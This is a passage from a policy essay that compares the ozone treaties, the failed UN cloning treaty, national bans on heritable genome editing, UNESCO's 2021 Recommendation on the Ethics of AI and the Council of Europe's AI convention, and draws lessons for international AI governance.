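Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The UN's 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), which covers a November report by NASA and NOAA, gives a later estimate for the Antarctic hole's recovery, the 2070s. The full report of the next UN assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of 2026.

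The 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979, a year after one of the smallest in decades. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, attributes the hole's size mainly to unusually strong and persistent winds around Antarctica. The long-term trend in ozone-depleting chemicals is a better measure of the treaty's effect. By 2025, the excess of these chemicals over the Antarctic had fallen by about a third from its peak around 2000, according to a NOAA scientist in IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025).

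The treaty does not restrict ozone-depleting substances that factories use as raw materials for other chemicals, and at current rates, leaks from this use could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, trace the exemption to an assumption that only 0.5% of the amount produced would escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports their finding that about 3.6% now escapes and that this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, when negotiators had expected it to decline. Governments discussed the problem at their 2025 meeting but could not agree on a response (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

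Almost all parties have met their first HFC targets, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). But funding is shrinking. In November 2026 the parties gave the Multilateral Fund $695 million for the next three years, of which only $360 million is new, and EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates thought this too little. The previous three-year budget was $965 million, and the treaty's own economic panel had estimated that between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion was needed for the new one, according to allAfrica. *An urgent need to reduce emissions*, by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, says the United States had complained that the previous budget was too high. If the shortfall continues, developing countries could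 fairly say that the rich ones are abandoning the bargain of 1990.

### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

By 2010 every country was supposed to have stopped making CFCs for ordinary uses. But in 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas once widely used to make insulating foam, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Yet governments were reporting almost no production of it. Other scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and the Environmental Investigation Agency found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the gas because it was cheap.

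China disputed how much of the gas its factories had made, but it inspected them, closed illegal plants and prosecuted some of the people responsible. By 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. The treaty's other members did not impose penalties. In South Sudan News Agency's *Scientists said the recovery of the ozone layer is back on track*, Durwood Zaelke, who heads a research and advocacy group in Washington, credits the treaty's managers with a solution that required no admission of guilt. Montzka warns in the same article that foam from those years still contains an unknown amount of the gas, which could delay recovery by a few more years.

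This was a much easier case than North Korea's plutonium. The Chinese government could shut down some small foam makers without giving up anything it cared about, and foreign scientists could measure the gas from outside China. But emissions had been rising for about five years before anyone reported it, partly because monitoring stations cover the world unevenly. EcoPortal reports that possible hosts for new stations are worried about legal liability and control over their data. The problem also extends beyond CFC-11, since measured emissions of another gas, HFC-23, remain well above what countries report.

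### A dispute over cost and fairness

No religion or political philosophy required CFCs. A fridge with a new refrigerant still keeps food cold, so Iran, the Vatican and China could all ratify the treaty without giving up anything sacred or changing how they were governed.

India's demand for compensation was a moral argument, but it relied on a principle that the paying countries shared with most societies, that whoever causes damage should help to repair it. The demand could also be met with money, and India and China joined after the donors had agreed to pay. This was mainly a conflict of interests, judged by whether a better share of the benefits would end the dispute. The treaty shows that states with very different cultures can all accept a demanding rule when it does not interfere with their cultures. It is weak evidence about rules on what an AI model may say about religion or the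 government, because those rules would interfere.

### Which of these conditions AI shares

CFCs, like the most capable AI models today, came from a small number of companies. One of them, the American company DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply. DuPont also expected to sell the substitutes, so a phase-out offered it a new market. AI companies have no such substitute to sell, because customers who want a more capable model will not accept a less capable one. The closest equivalent would be cheaper safety tests and safeguards, which would reduce the 3 that each country gives up in Barrett's example.

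CFCs also offered no military advantage, so a government that gave them up early faced nothing like the testing trap. The scientific evidence is also less settled for AI, although governments signed the Montreal Protocol before they knew what had caused the ozone hole. They began with modest limits and a procedure for tightening them. An AI treaty could copy that procedure to keep a limit on computing power up to date.

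Members could withhold advanced chips and access to leading models from outsiders. Access might also serve part of the Multilateral Fund's purpose, since developing countries already ask for it at the United Nations. But the trade ban worked as an incentive because a country could escape it by joining or by keeping to the limits. China cannot escape American export controls on chips this way, since they apply whatever safety rules it adopts. Other countries also could not easily use a trade ban to force either of the two leading AI powers to join. A power that stayed out would have its own models and could offer them to other outsiders, who would then lose much less by staying out as well.

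## Human cloning and heritable genome editing

In August 2001 an Italian embryologist, Severino Antinori, claimed that 700 couples were ready to take part in an attempt to clone a baby, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Puts Off U.N. Ban on Cloning*. France and Germany asked the United Nations for a binding ban that year. Almost every government already condemned cloning people and no country had a cloning industry to protect, so a treaty looked as easy to agree on as the Montreal Protocol, which had not required any government to change its view of right and wrong. In March 2005, however, the General Assembly adopted only a non-binding declaration, and fewer than half of its members voted for it.

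### One technique with two uses

To clone a mammal, scientists replace the nucleus of an egg with one from a body cell of the animal they want to copy, then stimulate the egg to grow into an embryo. In reproductive cloning, they implant the embryo in a womb, as they did to produce Dolly the sheep in 1996. In research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, they take stem cells from the embryo when it is a few days old, which destroys it. They hoped to turn these cells into tissue that a patient's body would not reject.

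Delegates opposed reproductive cloning for different reasons. At the first debate, recorded in the United Nations' *In Opening Debate on Human Cloning Ban, Some Speakers Urge Outright Prohibition*, Japan's delegate said that asexual reproduction could confuse the social order and that the low chance of success endangered life. France's delegate objected to anyone fixing a child's characteristics in advance. Langlois (2017) writes in *The global governance of human cloning* that even ethicists who defend cloning as a reproductive freedom mostly agree that it is too dangerous to attempt for now. These reasons all supported the same rule, so reproductive cloning was a good subject for an incompletely theorized agreement.

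Research cloning was harder because it raises the question of an embryo's moral status. *UN Begins Considering “Clone and Kill” Convention*, from C-Fam, a group that campaigned for a total ban, reports that the Vatican's envoy, Archbishop Renato Martino, called research cloning "an even more serious offence against human dignity". On that view, a treaty against reproductive cloning alone would have banned the lesser wrong and left the greater one legal. But to someone who thinks a days-old embryo lacks moral status, banning the research would deny patients a possible cure for no good reason.

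### How the negotiation widened

France and Germany wanted the treaty to cover only reproductive cloning, although both prohibited research cloning at home, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005*. They thought a wider ban could not win enough support. The United States and Spain proposed one anyway. According to the United Nations summary of an October 2002 meeting, Germany's delegate, Christian Much, complained that the American approach mixed issues that states agreed on with issues that they did not. The Assembly's legal committee put off a decision for a year.

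By the autumn of 2003 the committee had two rival drafts. The United States supported Costa Rica's draft, which called for a treaty against all cloning of human embryos. Belgium's draft, whose sponsors included Britain, China and Japan, would have banned reproductive cloning and required each state to ban, suspend or regulate other cloning of human embryos. Iran, speaking for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the question for two years so that states could look for consensus, and the committee agreed by one vote. In December the Assembly shortened the delay to one year, according to UN News' *General Assembly delays debate on reproductive cloning treaty by a year* (2003).

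Delegates considered the same drafts in 2004 and deadlocked again. That November, they gave up on a treaty and turned to a declaration proposed by Italy.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2003, committee: postpone for two years | 80 | 79 | 15 |
| February 2005, committee: replace the declaration's main clause on cloning | 52 | 55 | 42 |
| February 2005, committee: recommend the declaration | 71 | 35 | 43 |
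| March 2005, General Assembly: adopt the declaration | 84 | 34 | 37 |

The roll-calls in the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* do not show a division between East and West. In 2003 most Muslim countries, China, India, Japan, Russia and much of western Europe voted to postpone. The United States, most of Latin America, several Catholic countries in Europe and many African and Pacific island states voted against. In 2005 Britain, France, China, India, Japan and Brazil opposed the declaration, while the United States, Germany, Italy and most of Latin America supported it. The Islamic countries' common position was to abstain, but Saudi Arabia, Morocco and several others voted for it in the Assembly.

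A country's vote also did not reliably reflect its culture or even its laws. Spain sponsored the wider ban in 2003, but after a change of government in 2004 it favoured research cloning and voted against the declaration. Norway prohibited both kinds of cloning but voted against the declaration because the text lacked general support. The Washington Times (2003) pointed out that the treaty the United States wanted would have been stricter than American law.

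### Appeals to diversity

Defenders of research cloning made most of the appeals to cultural diversity. In October 2004, Britain's delegate said it would be totally wrong for the UN to override the position his country had reached, and that Britain would not sign a total ban (United Nations, 2004). Singapore's delegate accused the other side of imposing its value judgments. China's delegate dropped an earlier objection to including rules on research cloning in the treaty, and called this a concession out of respect for other countries' morals.

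Kenya's delegate gave the universalist reply, reported in the United Nations' *Ethical Issues Stressed as Legal Committee Continues Debate on Two Draft Texts* (2004). He argued that states had adopted common human rights despite their religious and cultural differences, and that cloning needed a common standard too. To someone who regards an embryo as a person, letting each country decide on cloning would be like letting each country decide whether murder was legal. China's concession therefore meant little to the other side, who wanted to abolish the practice rather than regulate it.

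### Why vague wording failed

In the final text, the Assembly called on states to prohibit all human cloning "inasmuch as" it was incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. The phrase could mean "because", which would condemn every kind of cloning, or "to the extent that", which would let each government decide. South Africa's delegate thought the wording was deliberately ambiguous so that countries could continue their research if they wished, and abstained. Britain's delegate feared that others would read it as a total ban and voted against the text, according to the United Nations report of the vote.

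The drafters of the Universal Declaration had used vague words such as "brotherhood" without much trouble. Vagueness worked less well in the cloning negotiations because delegates had spent three years hearing what their opponents wanted to achieve with the words, and Nigeria's delegate called the text a stepping stone to a total ban. South Korea's delegate also appealed to dignity, but in defense of research cloning, which he said would reaffirm it by relieving suffering.

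European governments had already reached a narrower agreement in 1998, when the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union, opened for signature a binding protocol that bans creating a "human being" genetically identical to another. The protocol left the definition of "human being" to national law, and the Netherlands declared that it understood the term to mean someone who had been born. By 2016, 23 of the council's 47 members had ratified the protocol, according to Langlois. This is evidence that states with different views of the embryo could share a treaty on reproductive cloning, but even in Europe about half of them had not ratified it.

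### Could a narrow treaty have passed?

The delegates' statements suggest that governments ranked the possible outcomes roughly as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Narrow treaty | No treaty | Total ban |
| United States, Costa Rica | Total ban | No treaty | Narrow treaty |
| Norway (in 2002) | Total ban | Narrow treaty | No treaty |

Given these rankings, there was no treaty that both Britain and the United States would have preferred to no treaty at all. Norway also considered research cloning wrong, but wanted to start by banning what it could. The outcome depended on whether opponents of research cloning thought a narrow treaty was better than none.

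Liechtenstein's delegate argued that a narrow treaty, banning only reproductive cloning, was better for everyone. It would discourage unethical behaviour in all states and encourage it in none, because any country could still ban research cloning itself. The United States replied that banning only one use would in effect authorise the other. This is a weak legal argument, since a treaty against landmines does not authorise other weapons. An American official told the Los Angeles Times, more persuasively, that a law that allows scientists to create cloned embryos but forbids them to let any develop into babies requires the embryos' destruction. A government that considered this killing had a reason not to help write such a law, even if its refusal left reproductive cloning legal in some countries. Robert George, a Princeton bioethicist who advised the American delegation, said that his side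 would rather tolerate some human clones than permit an industry of embryo destruction.

The Americans also doubted that anyone could enforce a narrow ban. They feared that once laboratories had cloned embryos, a clinic could implant one in private, and the authorities would have no acceptable way to intervene in the pregnancy. Lilienthal's consultants had used similar reasoning when they proposed to ban national uranium mines. So far, experience has not confirmed the fear about cloning. Britain has allowed research cloning for over two decades, and nobody has shown that a cloned child has been born there or anywhere else. But scientists first obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo only in 2013, so there have been few embryos to misuse.

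France and Germany hoped the United States would oppose a narrow treaty without trying to block it, and if it had, the treaty could probably have passed in 2002. By then about 40 countries supported a total ban, enough to prevent consensus, and by September 2003 a majority seemed to favour it. That majority could have started negotiations on a total ban, but a treaty without Britain, China, Japan and South Korea would have mainly bound countries that had no wish to do the research. Supporters of a narrow treaty had those four countries on their side and could have negotiated one outside the UN, as opponents of landmines did in 1997. They did not try, which suggests that their own laws already gave them most of what they wanted.

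UNESCO reopened the question in 2008. Its independent experts recommended a treaty, then further discussion, then a treaty again, before the organisation dropped the subject in 2011. The experts' outgoing chair thought consensus was impossible because the underlying disagreement was about the status of the embryo. Langlois puts more of the blame on the procedure, because a strict consensus rule gave every expert a veto. That veto may explain UNESCO's failure, but it explains less about the General Assembly's, where states voted and still could not bind those that disagreed.

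Meanwhile, much of the reason for the quarrel had disappeared. In 2006 and 2007, scientists learned to turn ordinary body cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells, without using an egg or embryo. Research cloning then became far less important to medicine than either side had expected.

### He Jiankui's experiment

Heritable genome editing means altering the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo that becomes a child, who can pass the change on. It became much easier after 2012, when scientists described how to use CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. Brokowski (2018), in *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, found 61 ethics statements on heritable editing from the previous three years.

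In November 2018, just before an international summit on genome editing in Hong Kong, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics could already wash sperm to prevent him from infecting his children. The girls therefore faced the risks of editing, including accidental changes elsewhere in their DNA, for little medical benefit. A third edited child was born in 2019.

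Scientists in China and abroad condemned the experiment but disagreed about what to do next. The summit's organisers judged the risks too great for clinical trials but said it was time to define "a rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards them, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*. In March 2019 a group including Eric Lander, Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier called in *Nature* for a moratorium. Like the Franco-German proposal, theirs was limited to reproduction. It covered edited embryos that would become children, but not laboratory research. Countries would have agreed to wait for a fixed period, after which each could decide for itself.

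Since 2003 China had prohibited the use of edited embryos to start a pregnancy, but only in ministry rules without serious penalties. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and convicted two colleagues. In 2021 China made it a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison, to implant an edited or cloned human embryo. Lawmakers could do this without deciding what an embryo is, because the crime begins with implantation.

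### Many national bans and no world treaty

*Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis et al., 2020) is the most complete count of national rules. It covers 106 countries, 96 of which had relevant laws, guidelines or treaty commitments. Seventy-five prohibited using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy, five of them with exceptions, and no country in the survey expressly permitted it. The countries differed much more about editing embryos in the laboratory, which 23 prohibited and 11 expressly allowed.

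A similar disagreement stopped the cloning treaty, but this one blocked nothing because governments did not have to settle both questions in one text. *Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context* (Rosemann, Balen and colleagues, 2019) treats differences in values as a central problem for international governance. The national laws suggest that the problem depends heavily on the scope of the rule. Drafters of any prohibition, including those proposed for AI, can expect wider support if they ban only the act that nearly everyone rejects, unless some states consider the narrower ban wrong in itself.

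A regional treaty, the Council of Europe's 1997 convention on biomedicine, also forbids interventions that aim to change the genome of a person's descendants (Hildt, 2016, *Human Germline Interventions*). Britain never joined because it found the convention's limits on embryo research too strict, and Germany never joined because it found them too lax, but both countries still prohibit heritable editing.

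In 2021 an expert committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended practical measures instead of a new treaty. It wanted researchers to register clinical trials, and countries to ensure that trials took place only where a government supervised them. It also proposed a confidential way to report suspicious work. This last measure addressed a failure in He's case, in which several American scientists had known of his plans and told no authority.

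### What national bans miss

A patient or scientist can avoid a national ban by going to any one country that permits the procedure or has no rule on it. In 2016 a New York doctor, John Zhang, announced the birth of a boy with DNA from three people. His team had transferred the embryo in Mexico because American rules blocked the procedure. The technique replaces the small amount of DNA outside the nucleus and is not genome editing, but someone could evade a ban on editing in the same way.

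Companies have since begun to prepare for heritable editing. In 2025 the American firm Preventive announced about $30 million for research on correcting disease genes in embryos, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it had looked at places where the work might be legal, including the United Arab Emirates. Preventive said it would not proceed unless research showed the method was safe. Another start-up, Manhattan Genomics, announced similar aims. In May 2025 three organisations representing scientists and companies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. Most of the start-ups' potential competitors work on treatments that make no heritable changes, and a scandal over edited babies could damage those competitors too.

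Some bans are also weaker than a count of countries suggests. In the United States, a clause that Congress has attached to the annual budget since 2015 prevents regulators from considering applications for trials of heritable editing, but it lapses if Congress doesn't renew it. South Africa's law prohibits manipulating embryos "for the purpose of the reproductive cloning of a human being", and lawyers disagree about whether this covers editing. Langlois finds that many cloning laws name the technique used to make Dolly the sheep and may not apply to newer ones.

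A treaty could close some of these gaps by obliging its members to prosecute their own citizens for procedures carried out abroad, but it could not force a country that profited from visiting patients to join. National bans and professional norms have worked fairly well so far, mainly because few scientists want to take the risk and because a country that forbids heritable editing loses little to one that allows it. This would change if governments came to believe that editing could make their citizens healthier or more intelligent than those of rival countries.

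The near-universal opposition to heritable genome editing depends on the method being unsafe. When the third international summit on human genome editing met in London in 2023, its organisers called heritable editing unacceptable "at this time". If scientists learn to correct a gene for a fatal disease without damaging anything else, people who objected only to the risk will no longer have a reason to oppose it. Those who think parents should never choose their descendants' genes will still object, and governments will then have to argue about values, which they can leave aside under the present bans.

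## UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI

UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI by acclamation on 23 November 2021. In 2011, by contrast, UNESCO had given up trying to write rules on human cloning. The states that adopted the Recommendation included China, Russia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and every country in the European Union. The United States had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and could only observe the negotiations.

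The Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence sets out four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas, including health and the environment. It is soft law, so governments did not sign or ratify it. Their only firm duty is to report to UNESCO on how they have implemented it.

### From 24 experts to 193 governments

UNESCO's members asked for the Recommendation in November 2019. In March 2020 its head, Audrey Azoulay, appointed 24 independent experts from all of UNESCO's regions, who wrote a first version in six weeks. An online consultation then drew more than 800 responses, according to UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), and about 1,000 people joined regional meetings and workshops. Together they made more than 50,000 comments. The experts finished a revised draft in September 2020.

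Governments then negotiated the draft. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021) records that 48 members sent written comments. In April 2021, specialists nominated by governments met online for five days but covered only a small part of the draft. In the informal talks that followed, delegates discussed more than 300 amendments in a little over 40 hours, and many withdrew amendments that nobody else supported. At a second five-day session in June, they approved most of the paragraphs one by one. Natorski (2024), in *Compromise in multilateral negotiations and the global regulation of artificial intelligence*, describes intense negotiations over every detail and many controversies among the members.

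Only 102 members took part in the two sessions, so 91 of the governments that adopted the text did not help negotiate it there. Even so, many more countries had a say than in the drafting of the Universal Declaration.

### What governments changed

The final text, UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), differs from the experts' draft of September 2020 in several important places.

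| Subject | Experts' draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| How members apply it | "apply the provisions" | "apply on a voluntary basis" |
| Conflicts between values | "inevitable trade-offs" | "there may be tensions" |
| Learning that an algorithm made a decision | People have "the right to be aware" | People "should be fully informed" |
| Duty of advanced countries to the least advanced | "an obligation of solidarity" | "a responsibility of solidarity" |
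| Grounds of discrimination | Include sexual orientation and gender identity | Omit both, but add "any other grounds" |
| Privacy | Protected at "the personal and collective level" | No mention of a collective level |
| Fourth value | "Living in harmony and peace" | "Living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies" |

Some of the changes weakened governments' commitments. The word "voluntary" made no legal difference, since a recommendation is not binding, but it reassured governments that disliked parts of the text. The lack of legal force also helped the majority keep strong wording. When Russia and Iran asked for a reference to national law in the passage on open data, most delegations refused, because a non-binding text was already understood to respect each country's laws.

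Other changes gave human rights more weight. The experts had written that trade-offs between the values were inevitable, as a value pluralist would. The final text states that the values may conflict, but that any limit on a human right must be lawful, necessary and proportionate. Global Partners Digital (2021), a group that works on human rights and technology, had criticised earlier drafts for leaving the relation between ethics and human rights unclear. It welcomed the greater prominence of human rights in the final version.

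Delegates also argued about what counts as a right, and some wanted to include only those listed in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The compromise kept privacy as a right but changed learning about an algorithm's decision from a right to something that "should" happen. Britain and Singapore preferred the Declaration's 1948 wording on privacy and asked the rapporteur to record this.

A working group drew up the Recommendation's list of prohibited grounds for discrimination in April. The full meeting did not approve it, but delegates accepted the same list weeks later. The phrase "any other grounds" lets each government decide whether the list covers gay people, whom some governments protect and others prosecute.

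### How the text accommodates different traditions

The fourth value rests on the idea that every human being "belongs to a greater whole". When the British delegation asked where this idea came from, the answer was Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy often summarised as "I am, because we are". The paragraph does not use the word Ubuntu, much as the Universal Declaration used "conscience" for the Confucian *ren*. UNESCO's wording is the better translation, because someone who knows Ubuntu would recognise it. However, it is hard to think of an AI product that this paragraph would rule out but the paragraphs on human rights would allow.

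The word "harmony" was removed from the same passage. Harmony is a central idea in Confucian thought, but the Chinese government has also used "harmonious society" as a political slogan, and Chinese internet users jokingly call a post deleted by censors "harmonised". These associations may explain the removal.

The Recommendation requires respect for diversity, but only in ways that are "consistent with international law, including human rights law". Governments adopted the same order of priority in Vienna in 1993. Russia and Iran challenged it in June 2021 by trying to delete a reference to the precedence of human rights. Russia also wanted to delete a reference to local customs and religious traditions from the same paragraph, which is surprising for a government that presents itself as a defender of tradition. It may have objected to both phrases because people could appeal to them against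 the state. The other delegations kept the original wording because they thought the balance was too delicate to disturb.

Russia and Iran repeatedly asked UNESCO's rapporteur to record their concerns, but the disputes did not simply set authoritarian governments against democratic ones. Japan doubted that members should permanently rule out legal personality for AI systems. Singapore worried that a passage on sharing computer code could harm privacy, intellectual property and cybersecurity. Russia wanted the text to name minority languages because it feared that "local languages" would leave some speakers out.

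### The ban on social scoring and mass surveillance

In most of the text, UNESCO asks governments to promote, consider or assess something. The wording is much firmer in paragraph 26, under which AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". The matching paragraph of the experts' draft had no such ban. AlgorithmWatch's *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* praised the wording on mass surveillance and said that the European Union's draft AI law lacked it.

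Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) noted that some member states were known to use AI for this kind of surveillance. China is the clearest case. In Xinjiang, police have combined cameras, phone checks and personal records in a single system that picks out people, mostly Uyghurs and other Muslims, for investigation. Police in Moscow have used facial recognition to find and detain protesters, and in 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated a peaceful demonstrator's rights by doing so. In 2022, Iranian officials announced plans to use facial recognition to identify women who did not cover their hair.

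All three governments had accepted the ban, which was easy to do because paragraph 26 defines neither social scoring nor mass surveillance. China can call its surveillance system in Xinjiang counterterrorism and deny that its fragmented social credit system amounts to social scoring. Democracies benefit from the vagueness too. Police in London scan the faces of passers-by to look for wanted people, which campaigners call mass surveillance but the British government does not.

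The European Union later turned part of this ban into law. Since February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited social scoring and restricted police use of live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for serious crimes. Companies that break these rules risk large fines. The Act has to specify which scores and searches it covers. The 27 member governments spent years negotiating it, even though they already shared a legislature and a court.

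### What followed

UNESCO's main tool for implementing the Recommendation is the readiness assessment. Governments that volunteer answer questions about their laws, society and culture, economy, education and research, and infrastructure, and receive suggestions for improvement. During the negotiations, Russia argued that UNESCO should offer such assessments only on request and not evaluate its members. Others disagreed, but delegates had already added the words "interested Member States". By 2025, UNESCO counted about 70 countries that had begun or finished an assessment. That is wide use for a voluntary tool, but it is weak evidence of compliance, because the assessment examines whether a country is prepared to govern AI, not whether its police obey paragraph 26.

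There is some evidence that the Recommendation has influenced law. Chile was the first country to complete the assessment. It then revised its national AI policy, and in May 2024 its government sent Congress an AI bill that drew partly on UNESCO's text but took its risk categories from the European Union's AI Act. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) reports that several developing countries have adopted UNESCO's principles and that Latin American and Caribbean governments expressly aligned themselves with them in the Santiago Declaration, though these endorsements are themselves statements of principle.

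The United States rejoined UNESCO in July 2023, and Biden administration officials argued that China would otherwise have more influence over international AI norms. Two years later, the Trump administration announced that the country would leave again at the end of December 2026. It accused UNESCO of promoting divisive social and cultural causes, objected to its support for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, and criticised its admission of Palestine.

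The AI text refers to the same development goals that the US administration criticised and has a chapter on gender, although the administration did not single it out. In 2021, the Russian delegation objected that not all countries recognise the concept of "gender diversity". The US position on this point is now closer to Russia's than to that of most European governments. After the withdrawal, the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, will again be outside the organisation that oversees the text. Those companies will still have to follow any laws that other countries base on it.

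### Do shared words have shared meanings?

*The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, 2019), the best-known study of documents on AI ethics, compared 84 sets of guidelines and sorted their contents into eleven principles. No principle appeared in every document, but five appeared in more than half: transparency (the most common, in 73 documents), fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. The documents also differed on what these principles meant, why they mattered and how to apply them.

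That study describes a period before UNESCO's text and the public use of chatbots. It also counted documents, so countries whose companies and institutes wrote many guidelines had more weight. Most of the guidelines came from rich countries, and its search covered only a few European languages.

Younas (2025), in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, reached a more optimistic conclusion from a larger collection, the Linking AI Principles database. It contains more than 100 documents from governments, companies and research institutes, including Google and the Chinese companies Baidu and Tencent. He found that the documents converge on ten themes, among them fairness, privacy, safety and human dignity. In his view, these values emerge when cultures influence one another, so they do not belong to any one tradition.

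Younas's evidence supports a weaker claim, that the documents agree about which subjects matter. He calls his method an "interpretive reading" of the project's keywords, and he does not count how many documents share each theme or how they use it. Two documents that share the keyword "fairness" may still recommend different things. Younas accepts this, since he writes that fairness may come from equal rights, social harmony or divine justice. He also notes that the documents increasingly refer to one another, which he takes as a sign of dialogue, but later authors could equally have copied a few influential texts.

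For *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) held 45- to 60-minute interviews with 14 experts from ten countries, including Kenya, Ghana, Bangladesh, New Zealand, Jamaica and France. They asked the experts to define bias, explainability, fairness, transparency and privacy "based on your cultural context" and then to discuss how AI affected their communities.

Many participants used the familiar terms but defined them differently. They described privacy as something families and communities negotiate together. Transparency meant being able to question a system and hold someone responsible. One participant described farmers who grew uncomfortable sharing data because nobody could explain how an AI tool predicted rain. Fairness meant having access to AI at all, and a Kenyan participant said that people felt left behind without a chatbot that answered in Swahili.

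These differences come from power as much as from culture. Participants complained that companies took data without consent, designed products elsewhere and paid people badly to label violent material. A Ghanaian expert said that foreign platforms apply their own rules on nudity, although Ghana's customs and laws differ. The conflict over nudity involves values, but people in any culture object to being paid too little, and farmers in Bangladesh and France could both distrust a forecast that nobody can explain.

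Oguine and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small to represent any country. It also had no participants from China or India. Ten of the 14 participants worked in research or universities, so their shared profession may explain some of the similarities in their answers. The question also invited them to look for cultural differences. With only one American and one French participant, the study could not establish that people in the West understand the words differently. The paper attributes one of its main quotations on privacy, about Māori families, to a participant it lists under Bangladesh.

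Oguine and colleagues count UNESCO's Recommendation among the frameworks based on the assumption that meanings are stable and universal. But the participants' definitions of two of the five words are close to UNESCO's own. The Recommendation includes access to the benefits of AI under fairness, and it says explanations should suit their context. The main difference is over privacy. The experts' 2020 draft protected privacy at the collective level, an idea the participants later said was missing from global frameworks. The final text omits that wording, although it does call for respect for Indigenous peoples' control of their own data.

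### A binding treaty among fewer states

The Council of Europe, which had written the binding protocol on cloning, tried to write a binding agreement on AI as well. From 2022 to 2024 its 46 members negotiated a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law with the European Union and eleven other states: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Argentina, Peru, Uruguay, Australia, Japan, Israel and the Vatican. China and India did not take part, nor did any African country. Russia had lost its membership in March 2022 after invading Ukraine.

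Even this narrower group disagreed about how much the treaty should cover. The European Union wanted it to apply fully to private companies, while the United States and several others wanted to limit the obligations to public authorities. Under the final text, each government must apply the treaty to its public bodies but may choose other measures to deal with risks from companies. The treaty does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also leaves out most research on systems that are not yet in use.

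The convention does not ban mass surveillance and only requires each party to assess whether some uses of AI call for a ban or a moratorium. UNESCO's members, including China and Russia, had already agreed to stronger wording in a non-binding text. The governments that negotiated the convention had much more similar legal traditions, yet they exempted their security services from the binding treaty. The main obstacle was governments' own interests, since few want to give up surveillance powers they might need.

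The convention opened for signature in September 2024. Britain, the United States, Israel, the European Union and six smaller European countries signed on the first day, and Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine followed in 2025. It enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. A year after it opened, no signatory had ratified it. The Biden administration signed for the United States, and American ratification would require a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

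### Starting from problems in Africa and South-East Asia

Governments can also start with practical problems and leave general principles for later. In *Pragmatic pluralism*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) argue that regional organisations outside the West already do this. They analysed 327 documents published between 2015 and 2024 by the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the G20 group of large economies, and Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a trade forum. They used a language model to help sort the documents by theme and checked the quotations themselves.

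The African Union, with 55 members, adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024. It wants data that reflect African cultures, and it treats wider access and training as part of governing AI. ASEAN published a voluntary guide the same year, asking companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI and to prevent algorithms from worsening discrimination. Turobov and colleagues also highlight ASEAN's attention to 117 million informal workers, whom rules written for formal employers would not cover.

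Turobov and colleagues call different methods "functionally equivalent" when they achieve the same result. To reduce bias, for example, one region might test a system under supervision before its release, while another might require better training data. This idea is useful because it would let countries cooperate without copying one another's laws. But Turobov and colleagues studied what organisations wrote and did not measure whether any of the methods reduced bias. Many of the themes they found in all four organisations, such as gender equality and digital transformation, are as general as UNESCO's principles.

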